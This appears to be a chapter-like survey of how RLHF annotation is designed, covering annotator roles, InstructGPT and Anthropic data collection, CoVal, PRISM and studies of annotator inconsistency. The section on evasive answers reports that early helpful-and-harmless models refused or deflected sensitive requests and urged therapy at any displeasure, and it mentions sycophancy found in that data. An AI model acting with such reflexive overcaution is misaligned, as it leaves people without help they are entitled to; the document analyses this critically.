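Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. In one, they extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, so they should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them freely.

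Annotators may instead provide evidence. Some know facts that the designers don't, such as whether a drug dose is correct. Others show what a community thinks, such as whether a song lyric is offensive. A designer who disagrees with these annotators has a reason to reconsider.

Annotators have authority if the designers should follow their judgment even when unpersuaded by it. Coyne thinks a lone annotator could hardly have this authority, but a randomly chosen, representative group might, as a kind of small legislature, if the company agrees to accept its decisions.

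The role affects every step of the collection:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' labels or with one another | Majority verdict |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare annotators with one another | Majority verdict |
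| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't expect agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Don't expect agreement | Whatever is fair, perhaps majority rule |

Suppose 101 people judge whether an answer is true, and each has an independent 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, so the requester loses little by recording only the majority's answer. But if the requester wants to know how a community is split over a lyric, and 60% find it offensive while 40% don't, recording only "offensive" leaves out the disagreement.

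A requester can't treat annotators as representatives of the public and also remove those who disagree with the designers. It is easier to treat annotators' judgments as both evidence and authority. For example, people may accept a jury's verdict both because it is likely to be right and because the court chose the jurors at random.

If the instructions leave the annotators' role unclear, some will guess what the company wants, some will try to work out the truth, and others will say what they themselves prefer. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suggests it may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

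### InstructGPT: annotators who agreed with the researchers

OpenAI's InstructGPT project is a clear case of extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", meaning those of the researchers and, through them, of OpenAI. The researchers wrote the annotators' instructions and settled difficult cases in a chat room.

The researchers also chose annotators with this in mind. According to Coyne, applicants ranked answers that the researchers had also ranked, and the researchers applied a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Applicants also flagged sensitive text and wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored the replies.

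A cutoff like this can remove people who disagree with the researchers about only one kind of question. For example, an applicant might agree with them on 85% of ordinary items but on only 15% of items about when to refuse a request. If a fifth of the test concerned refusals, the applicant's overall agreement would be 71%, which is below the cutoff. The people who passed would lean towards the researchers' view of refusals. That is the intended result for a project meant to extend the researchers' judgment, but it would be a serious fault in a survey of what the public wants.

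Screening also makes agreement harder to interpret. Some of the 73% agreement among the InstructGPT annotators probably came from selecting people who already thought alike.

One part of the screening fits the extension role poorly. Applicants rated their own ability to recognise sensitive text about different groups. That ability would be most useful if it let them see things the researchers couldn't, but an applicant who flagged an insult the researchers had missed would have scored lower for disagreeing with them.

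The instructions were also less explicit about the role than the published paper. Annotators were told to "evaluate these outputs to ensure that they are helpful, truthful, and harmless", and could take "harmless" to mean harmless in OpenAI's view, the public's or their own. The screening and the chat room probably steered most of them towards OpenAI's view.

There is a reasonable case for selecting annotators this way. Coyne argues that a company has some right to decide how its own product talks, and that extension leaves the company clearly responsible for the result. The argument is strongest for matters of style, such as whether a model should sound excited or neutral, and weaker for political questions, which Coyne would rather the public decide.

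### Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data: annotators who used their own definitions

By contrast, Anthropic collected data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) to test training techniques, not to define "helpful" and "harmless", so the researchers let crowdworkers interpret these words "as they see fit".

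The researchers chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They banned a few people for very poor work but did not filter anyone by agreement. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as much value for the money as a smaller dataset with more checking.

Coyne classifies this as evidence, because the researchers trusted the crowdworkers' own understanding. The way crowdworkers were selected fits that role only loosely, since someone who writes varied, intelligent conversations may judge helpfulness carefully without knowing much about who gets hurt by what. The researchers also discussed hard cases with crowdworkers on Slack, so some of the researchers' views probably entered the data anyway.

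| | InstructGPT | Helpful-and-harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| Whose view the researchers wanted | Their own | The crowdworkers' |
| Main test for annotators | Agreement with the researchers, and sample replies | Quality and variety of conversations |
| Disagreement with the researchers | A reason to reject an applicant | Not a reason to reject a worker |
| Where hard cases went | Shared chat room | Slack channel |

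The chat channels show how similar the two projects could be in practice. A crowdworker who can watch the requester discuss difficult examples has a good idea of which definition of "harmful" the requester prefers, even if the crowdworker is free to define it.

Other researchers have since audited this dataset, for example in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), and found signs of sycophancy in it. Later sections cover the audits and the sycophancy findings.

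### How evasive answers won

The helpful-and-harmless project also shows how the question annotators answer can affect a model's behaviour. Crowdworkers did two tasks. In one, they asked the model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. The researchers then treated the less harmful reply as the preferred one.

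Suppose a crowdworker asks how to take revenge on a noisy neighbour. One reply suggests slashing the neighbour's tyres, and the other refuses to help. The crowdworker correctly marks the first reply as more harmful, so the refusal becomes the preferred answer. The crowdworker can't choose a reply that asks what the neighbour did and suggests a way to settle the dispute unless the model produces one.

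Many models trained earlier in the project gave exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. Some recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained these models too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness, which they found unsurprising given how they had collected the data. After the first turn of a conversation, the models had never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

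Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, published later in 2022, attributes the evasiveness to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. That describes the labels accurately, but it doesn't mean the crowdworkers liked evasive answers. They had to say which reply was more harmful, and an empty refusal usually seems less harmful than the alternative. Some may also have favoured caution because it looked respectable or because they thought Anthropic wanted it. The paper doesn't distinguish between these causes.

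Constitutional AI replaced crowdworkers' harmlessness labels with a model's judgments based on written principles. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses the same comparison procedure with newer models. A language model wrote two answers to each of 4,000 prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini chose the one that better fitted a principle picked at random from a list. GPT-4.1 mini failed to choose in only about 25 cases with each of the two lists tested.

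Anthropic wanted a model that would explain its objections to a harmful request instead of avoiding the subject. Designers can state this aim directly in a written principle, whereas crowdworkers in the earlier task only picked the worse reply. The new method also shifted influence from the crowdworkers to the people who wrote the principles. In Coyne's terms, the principles extend the designers' judgment, because they are more specific than an instruction to avoid harm. The model that applies them supplies something like evidence from its training text. In a later variation, Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public chose the principles.

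### CoVal: separate rankings for oneself and for the world

OpenAI later asked for the public's views more directly, in a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries (OpenAI, 2025, *Collective alignment*). Roughly a third were in the United States, and all could read English. In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published criteria and ratings from the study in a dataset called CoVal (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*).

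The prompts were invented questions on contested subjects, each with four answers that took different positions. One user asked whether people should stop eating beef. The first answer weighed several considerations, the second defended personal choice, the third stressed beef's place in many cultures, and the fourth told people to stop.

For each prompt, participants went through these steps:

1. They flagged any answer that they considered unacceptable.
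2. They ranked the four answers by their own values and explained why.
3. They ranked the answers again by what would be best for the world, and explained that ranking too.
4. They judged how important the question was and whether it had one correct answer.
5. They rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to +10, and could add their own.

The two rankings separate what people like from what they think a model should do for everyone. OpenAI does not report how often the two rankings differ in either of its accounts, although the public data contain 18,384 pairs of rankings.

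On the beef question, eight of the 14 people who answered gave the same ranking twice. Four others only added or removed ties. The remaining two reversed the order of some answers. One of them personally liked the answer about culture best, but for the world ranked it last and the balanced answer first.

One question is far too few to estimate an overall rate. The task order may also have kept the rankings similar, because participants always ranked for themselves first and may not have wanted to contradict an explanation they had just written. Researchers could have measured this effect by having half the participants rank for the world first.

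CoVal also records participants' disagreement about what sort of question they were answering. In 47% of responses, they said the correct answer depended on a person's values or culture, and in 29% they said there was a single correct answer. Someone who believes there is one correct answer is giving evidence about a fact, while someone who thinks it depends on values is probably reporting a preference.

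OpenAI paid participants $60 for an opening survey and their first five prompts, and offered possible bonuses and paid follow-up work for thoughtful submissions. This probably produced fuller explanations, but it also gave people a reason to write what they expected OpenAI to find thoughtful.

### Who decided what to do with CoVal

OpenAI used the rankings that participants made by their own values to check its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A language model ranked the same four answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. The main disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

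The 80% figure depends partly on how the ranking model interpreted the Spec. Developers had also trained that model on data related to human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's for reasons that had little to do with the Spec.

OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposals and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Reviewers considered risks that participants had no reason to think about, such as whether a permissive rule would enable mass manipulation. Reviewers were also less willing to change the rules that rank highest in the Spec. Participants never saw the final proposals.

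The participants gave OpenAI evidence about public preferences but had no authority over its decisions. Coyne warns that a company can appear to share responsibility with the public while keeping control of the result. That warning applies only weakly here, because OpenAI described the exercise as input and listed legitimacy among its limitations. It would apply more strongly if OpenAI later defended a disputed rule by saying that the public had chosen it. The sample wouldn't support that claim, because participants had to read English and volunteer for paid online work.

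Hitzig and colleagues then used the participants' criteria to create two scoring guides for each prompt. The full version keeps nearly all the usable criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt, even when they conflict. The core version keeps up to four criteria that have high average ratings and don't conflict.

One prompt came from a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The full version has one criterion for a clear moral objection and another for a neutral tone that doesn't scold. The core version has neither. Under its criteria, the model should warn about legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders and not encourage job advertisements aimed at men.

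That may be a good guide for an answer, but it hides a disagreement that someone studying public preferences would want to see. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views in the sample. They also released the full version, partly so that others could combine the criteria differently.

They tested the guides with 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, who ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. The answer with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's pooled ranking about 75% of the time. The stated criteria therefore capture part of what people respond to, and predict a group's average much better than one person's choice.

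Asking people to reason more carefully can also change their answer. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026), five computer science students ranked CoVal answers and described the ideal behaviour. They then worked through the decisions behind an answer one at a time, and two of them changed their ideal answer. Five students are too few to show how common this is, but if it is common, quick rankings and considered views are different kinds of data, and a requester has to choose between them.

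Outsiders can compare these three collections because the companies published a lot about them. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) examines OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and concludes that companies disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders to judge whose values a deployed model reflects. It recommends treating RLHF partly as survey design, where the exact wording of a question matters.

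### Experiments on instructions and question wording

The three collections used different annotators, models, prompts and pay, so comparing them can't show what effect any one instruction had. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, varied the instructions and the question while keeping the task the same.

Participants were given a simple driving game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. Every move subtracts points, each coin adds one, reaching the destination adds 50, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. After learning the rules, participants compared pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long.

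Two sensible ways to compare such paths are by the score so far and by the best final score the vehicle could still reach. A path that collects a coin but heads away from the destination may rank higher on the first standard and lower on the second. Both standards use the same points, so people can switch between them without changing what they want from the game.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards one standard or the other. In the first experiment, they showed the relevant scores beside each path. In the second, they taught people a standard, had them practise with feedback and then asked which path was better by that standard. In a follow-up, they gave the same training but then switched to a different game, about a spaceship. In the last experiment in the table, they changed only the question.

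Each cell below gives the share of choices that matched a standard, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to move towards that standard.

| Change | People per group | Score so far | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the scores | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train people | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Train people, then switch games | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
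| Change only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing scores and training people both had large effects. People trained to use the score so far used it even though many had doubts about it. Asked how often they agreed with the rule, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), while those trained on the final score averaged 6.3. Annotators can evidently apply a standard they only partly accept, which is what extension requires. A requester who wants annotators' own opinions should therefore be careful with practice questions that have "correct" answers.

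Training people to use the score so far carried over to the spaceship game, but training them to use the final score had no detectable effect there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since these participants found it harder to focus and to work out the score. The control group was also close to that standard already, which left less room for improvement.

Changing only the question had a smaller effect. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" raised agreement with the score so far by about 10 percentage points. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" made no significant difference, perhaps because people already tended to judge paths that way.

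Another experiment added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could end badly. One group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers had chosen to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up. The wording had no significant effect on how well people's choices fit that outcome, but it unintentionally made them fit the quality of the decisions significantly better. Requesters who reword a question should therefore test the new wording.

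The changes also affected the reward functions learned from people's labels. When only the question in the original game changed, the learned reward function led to near-perfect driving more often than the control group's did. Training people to judge by the score so far made near-perfect driving less common than in the control group, even though their choices fitted that standard better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a technical difficulty in recovering rewards from that kind of data.

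The results of the wording experiment are fragile. With nine people per group, one participant who followed the score every time instead of half the time would raise the group's average by more than 5 points, about half the reported effect. The statistical tests treated each choice as a separate observation, although each person made about 50. The researchers also removed 33 of 60 participants for failing comprehension or attention checks. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but 1 of 11 from the group trained on the final score, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

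The driving game is also very different from comparing chatbot answers. Its points are fixed and known to everyone, whereas annotators who compare two replies to a grieving user may not share a goal. Wording could matter more to these annotators because they have less to guide them, or it could matter less if they have strong views about how a model should behave.

The closest evidence from language models comes from *Constitutional AI*. Anthropic instructed its crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful harmless reply to an evasive one when they compared the new models with the old ones. The older models' harmlessness scores were much closer together than in the previous study. Anthropic suspected that the new instruction had lowered the scores of the evasive models and raised those of the models trained only to be helpful. But it didn't assign crowdworkers to the old and new instructions at random,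 so other changes between the two studies could explain some of the difference.

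## PRISM: what participants say they value, what they reward and whether they repeat themselves

Requesters can also ask people what they value and then check whether their choices match. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records participants' stated values and their scores for chatbot answers. Other researchers have since used the data to test whether people reward what they say they value, and whether they give the same answer the same score twice.

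### The survey and the conversations

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific in November and December 2023 and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. The participants were born in 75 countries. The British and American samples roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and 33 smaller studies covered other countries. Everyone had to speak English, and the full sample skewed white, Western and educated.

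Participants first wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. They then moved sliders to show how far they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses".

After the survey, 1,396 of the participants talked to chatbots, usually in six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about a controversial subject. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the score as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant didn't see. The model with the highest score continued the conversation, giving two answers at a time for the participant to score.

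The researchers gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good. Participants consented to a study of people's preferences and to the publication of their data for research. The consent form didn't mention training an AI, so they had less reason than the players in the bargaining games to set an example for one, though some may have guessed that developers would use the data.

Participants had another motive for scoring a model highly, because their scores also determined which model they would talk to next. Kirk and colleagues warn that some people may have picked a "bad" model because an offensive one was more fun to talk to or provoke.

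### What people said they wanted

On the sliders, participants rated the importance of helpfulness and factual accuracy at about 89 out of 100 on average, good writing at 87 and safety at 81. They rated the importance of reflecting their own values at only 54 on average, and these ratings varied widely.

It is easy to agree that accuracy is important, but participants varied more when they used their own words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded the short instructions that participants wrote before using the sliders. About 49% asked for truthfulness, and every other value appeared in less than a quarter of the instructions. Many people who rated accuracy near the top of the scale had therefore not mentioned it a few minutes earlier. They were asked for only two to five sentences and may have taken accuracy for granted. Sepúlveda Coelho and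 Hale treat the answers as "top of mind" preferences, not complete lists.

Participants who did ask for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to give unpopular views. A slider marked "factual" would not capture these differences.

### What their scores rewarded

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the survey with 29,347 scores for answers to opening messages. They compared each person's scores only across answers to the same message, so a harsh scorer or a difficult question could not distort the result.

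They used software to measure 12 features of each answer. Seven were meant to stand in for attributes in the survey. For example, the software counted cautious phrases as a proxy for safety, and numbers and capitalised words as a proxy for factual content. The survey had not asked about the other five. The table shows how many points the score changed when an answer had one standard deviation more of a feature, with the other features, the model and the position on the screen held constant.

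| Feature of the answer | In the survey? | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.6 |
| Similarity to the user's message | Stand-in for helpfulness | +3.7 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | No | −2.1 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.9 |
| Absence of obvious defects | Stand-in for good writing | +1.6 |
| Cautious phrases | Stand-in for safety | +0.05 |

The model and the screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in scores within a conversation. Adding the seven stand-ins raised this to 22.6%, while adding the five other features instead raised it to 23.1%.

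Participants may have had good reason to reward length. Kirk and colleagues had told the models to keep to 50 words, so a longer answer may have contained more, and participants did see longer answers as more factual and informative. But training on these scores will probably make a model's answers longer. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on the PRISM scores, and it became wordier, among other changes. They brought back 530 of the original participants two years later for a blind comparison, and these people preferred the trained model to the original. Adapting the model to each person's past scores added surprisingly little.

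### Three ways to measure the same priority

If the survey answers were informative, people who cared more than others about an attribute should also have rewarded it more. Whether they did depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the attribute. They tried three measures:

1. The single stand-in from the text, such as the number of cautious phrases for safety.
2. A weighted mix of all 12 text features, chosen to predict how participants perceived the attribute in the answers they preferred.
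3. The model's reputation, meaning how other participants had rated that model's answers on the attribute.

They then estimated how much more a person rewarded an attribute when it was one standard deviation higher among that person's own priorities. The extra reward was 0.00 points with the single stand-in, 0.33 with the mix and 0.85 with the reputation. The difference between the single stand-in and the reputation held up under several checks, but the result for the mix was not clearly different from either.

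The most likely reason is that most of the proxy measures didn't measure what they were supposed to. For example, the number of cautious phrases in an answer had almost no relation to how safe participants thought it was. Someone who cares about safety has no reason to reward a warning to consult a professional when the question is harmless, such as one about pancakes.

A model that people rated highly on one attribute usually did well on all of them, so the link between people's priorities and the reputations of the models they favoured could have come from a general liking for good models. Chen and colleagues tested this by pairing each priority with the wrong attribute, for example by checking whether people who valued creativity favoured models known for safety, and the link disappeared. With the correct pairs, the link remained at about a third of its size after they removed each model's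 overall quality. Reputations average many people's impressions, which makes them more reliable than a measurement of one short text, and this may explain part of their advantage.

Even the largest of these effects is small. The best and worst answers to the same message were typically 52 points apart.

Participants' written comments revealed more about their length preferences than the sliders did. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. The software that searched for these requests found only about a fifth of them, so the figures are rough. Still, a requester who wants to know how long answers should be would learn more by asking about length than by asking how much people value being informed.

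### Self-presentation, poor self-knowledge or weak measures

Weak measurement is the best supported of several possible explanations for the mismatch between the sliders and the text stand-ins. Much of the mismatch went away when Chen and colleagues measured an attribute through other people's perceptions.

Poor self-knowledge probably plays some part. The reasons participants gave for choosing an answer closely followed their impressions of it, such as how helpful it seemed, and had little to do with its length or formatting. Someone may honestly report choosing the more informative answer without noticing that its length made it seem informative. But people who asked for shorter answers did reward length less, so they had some insight into their own taste. It is also hard to say how well any one person's statements matched their behaviour. Chen and colleagues estimated each person's taste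 from two random halves of their conversations, and the two estimates were almost unrelated (an average correlation of 0.02). With about six conversations per person, they would expect roughly that result even if people's tastes were stable.

One pattern in Chen and colleagues' results would fit self-presentation, though they did not test for it. Participants rated safety as important, yet cautious phrases added almost nothing to a response's score and refusals lowered it. Someone who wants to seem responsible might agree in a survey that AI must be safe, then mark down a chatbot for refusing to discuss abortion. But someone who sincerely cares about safety might also find that refusal pointless.

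The reputation result suggests that the survey answers were not merely for show, because they predicted which models people would favour. However, it concerns only differences between people. If everyone added ten points to the safety slider to look responsible, the average would be ten points too high, but those who care most about safety would still have the highest scores, so the link between priorities and behaviour would look the same. Participants also knew that researchers would see both the sliders and the scores, so anyone who wanted to keep up an image could have done so in both. Only an experiment that varies who sees the answers could distinguish between these possibilities.

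### The same answer with two different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM to test whether people have a stable preference to report. They sorted annotators' responses into four kinds and illustrated them with 44 cases in which one person scored identical answers from the same model at least 15 points apart.

| Kind of response | What it means | Example, with the scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
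| Non-attitude | The person has no opinion but answers anyway | A standard reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot, and it depends on what comes to mind | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The person misread the answer or misunderstood the task | An answer that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | 4 |
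| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though it may not be settled | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection isn't a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues would treat each kind differently. They would train on genuine preferences, drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, and improve the questions that produce constructed preferences. When artefacts appear, they would repair the task or screen annotators.

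The classification covers only 44 cases and relies heavily on judgment. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the shares can't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. They chose between the categories partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. That is why they classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, which reflects their reasoning about small talk more than a finding about annotators.

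Some of these scores were probably given at the same time, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as coming from separate occasions. One participant thanked a model for its advice, and the model replied that it was happy to have given tips on investing. The participant gave this reply scores of both 100 and 50. The same exchange is unlikely to have happened word for word in two conversations. After the opening message, PRISM showed two answers from the same model side by side, and answers to a simple thank-you could easily be identical, so the participant probably saw both at once.

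Scoring two identical answers differently is still odd, but it isn't a change of mind over time. The participant may have felt obliged to pick a winner. At least four of the published examples, including this one, have one score of exactly 50, so some people may have scored one answer and left the other slider in the middle.

### How common inconsistency is

Ghafouri and colleagues estimated how often people contradict themselves by looking for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, in PRISM and in a second dataset, PluriHarms. For *PluriHarms* (2026), annotators in the United States rated how harmful prompts were, not how harmful a model's answers were.

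Software measured how similar two prompts were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In PRISM, which contains exact repeats, the researchers required a similarity of at least 0.9. PluriHarms has no repeats, so they lowered the threshold to 0.7. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

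Both figures probably overstate the problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the rest, the participant scored two answers that differed at least slightly, and one may have been better.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by about 100 people. The researchers thought the prompts in four of these pairs differed in harmfulness. In one pair, for instance, the first prompt asked how a school records grades and the second asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Someone who rated the second prompt 20 points higher gave the response the researchers expected, but still counts towards the 35.7%. Judging by the paper's breakdown, this applies to about 106 of the 240 pairs of ratings classed as inconsistent. When Ghafouri and colleagues took the expected direction into account,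 they found strong inconsistency in 78 of the 673 pairs of ratings, or 11.6%.

The paper's appendix also gives a much higher figure for PRISM, with about 55% of 43,933 pairs inconsistent at the same similarity threshold. That is hard to reconcile with 19.9%, unless the larger count includes different models' answers to the same message, which people ought to score differently.

Strong preferences seem to be more repeatable than weak ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They were fairly consistent when they had called one answer "much better", but so inconsistent about "slightly better" that the researchers left those judgments out of their later tests. Developers who discard the strength of a preference therefore lose some evidence of which labels annotators would repeat.

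Ratings have been more consistent in other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale and later saw some of them again in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original. But one point is a quarter of that scale's range, so this was an easier test than staying within 15 points out of 100.

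### Inattention or no opinion

A simpler explanation is that people were careless. A tired participant near the end of an hour-long task could give a greeting any score. If so, better screening would solve most of the problem.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on the wording and the type of content. The first point is weak because attention checks measure little. The second is also weak for PRISM because the researchers used the type of content to help classify the cases.

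PluriHarms provides better evidence. Three of its seven pairs contain what the researchers considered the same request in different words. The table shows how people rated them.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm ratings | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
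| Overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Mostly the same people rated all three pairs, so random carelessness should have produced large differences about equally often on each. The 5% rate for the harmless questions about bankers is a rough estimate of that carelessness, and large differences were more than four times as common on the other pairs.

The security pair is the most informative. Annotators rated its two prompts almost equally on average, but more than a fifth of them changed their rating by over 30 points. We would expect this if they had no settled view on reverse-engineering and reacted to whichever words stood out. Some may not have understood the question.

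The reactor pair is harder to interpret. One annotator rated the first prompt 100 and the second 0, which Ghafouri and colleagues present as a striking example of sensitivity to wording. But annotators also rated the first prompt about 15 points higher on average. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and annotators may reasonably have thought the first prompt more dangerous, because it mentioned ignoring alarms while the second was about maximising power output.

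Carelessness probably explains many of the odd scores for greetings in PRISM, but not most of the changes on unfamiliar or technical questions in PluriHarms. Three pairs of prompts are too few to show how far this generalises.

### When removing inconsistent annotators changes the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency differently for this result. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variation in that person's ratings of random sets of prompts. A higher ratio counted as more inconsistent.

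The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers simulated five-person panels that called a prompt harmful if most members rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The paper's discussion refers to removing "only the most inconsistent annotators", but the simulation removed half of the annotators.

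The measure may also penalise careful people. Prompts on the same theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are. Suppose one annotator gives 10 to a question about how to avoid the risks of self-harm and 90 to a request for methods, while another gives 90 to both. The first annotator's ratings vary more within the theme and so look less consistent, even though that annotator read the prompts more closely. The second also has the higher average rating. If there are many annotators like these, the link between consistency and strictness reflects two styles of judging rather than a difference in data quality.

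The simulation shows that the verdict can depend on which annotators are chosen when a panel is small and opinion is divided. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model. Requesters also couldn't easily screen for consistency in advance, because annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

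### Whether a better noise model would be enough

Defenders of current methods can accept that people are inconsistent and still reject the new categories. Statisticians already have models that allow for unreliable annotators. For example, a developer could extend the Bradley-Terry formula like this:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(k × (r(A) − r(B)) + b)

Here k is the annotator's reliability and b is their bias towards the answer that appears first, which is A. An annotator with k = 0 and b = 0 is equally likely to choose either answer regardless of quality, so the model learns nothing about quality from their labels. A developer who varies the order of the answers can estimate b and remove it. Versions of this formula can also let reliability vary by question type.

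Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such extensions are available, but they object that a single noise term does not distinguish responses that carry no information about values from responses that are informative only for a particular wording. They also found that inconsistent annotators are more lenient about harm, which they say ordinary noise models would have difficulty explaining. That finding relies on the doubtful measure of consistency, so this second argument is not strong.

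Their objection matters more for collecting data than for analysing it. If people have no opinion about two greetings, treating their choices as random does little harm. But if a wording pushes everyone the same way, the developer needs to detect this and rewrite the question. Most preference datasets have only one wording and one label per comparison, so developers can't detect the effect by fitting a noise model to them.

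To collect the missing data, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds only $250 to a $5,000 project. For more important datasets, they also suggest adding reworded versions of 10–15% of the items.

### Why a steady wish to look good passes these tests

A steady wish to look good survives a second showing of the same pair, and a richer noise model wouldn't detect it either. Suppose that every answer has some degree of respectability, s, and that all annotators give it the same extra weight, c:

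P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + c × (s(A) − s(B)))

A reward model that scores each answer as r + c × s will fit these choices perfectly, but nothing in the data separates the quality part of the score from the respectability part.

Ghafouri and colleagues recognise the same limit when annotators interpret a word differently. Two annotators can both be perfectly consistent even if one always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and the other always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". They recommend interviewing annotators to find such differences. Interviews are less likely to reveal self-presentation, because an annotator who wants to impress the requester will probably want to impress the interviewer too.

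Filtering by consistency can even make this kind of bias worse. Suppose 100 annotators compare a frank answer with a more respectable one. Thirty always pick the respectable answer because they think someone is watching, and the other 70 have no preference and choose at random each time. If each person sees the pair once, the respectable answer gets about 65% of the choices. If the requester shows the pair twice and keeps only the people who choose the same answer both times, all 30 of the first group remain, along with about 35 of the others, and the respectable answer's share rises to 73%.

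The reasons PRISM participants gave for their choices were fairly stable from one conversation to another. When each person's conversations were randomly split in half, the correlations between the halves were between 0.55 and 0.76. This stability could reflect settled values, a habit of using the sliders in a certain way, or a consistent idea of what a thoughtful participant would say.

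## Annotators who vote to move the result

An annotator who gives the same labels every time may be trying to steer the model. People in the bargaining games gave up money to make an AI fairer. Someone who cares that much about how a model behaves may find that exaggerating an answer moves the model further than answering honestly.

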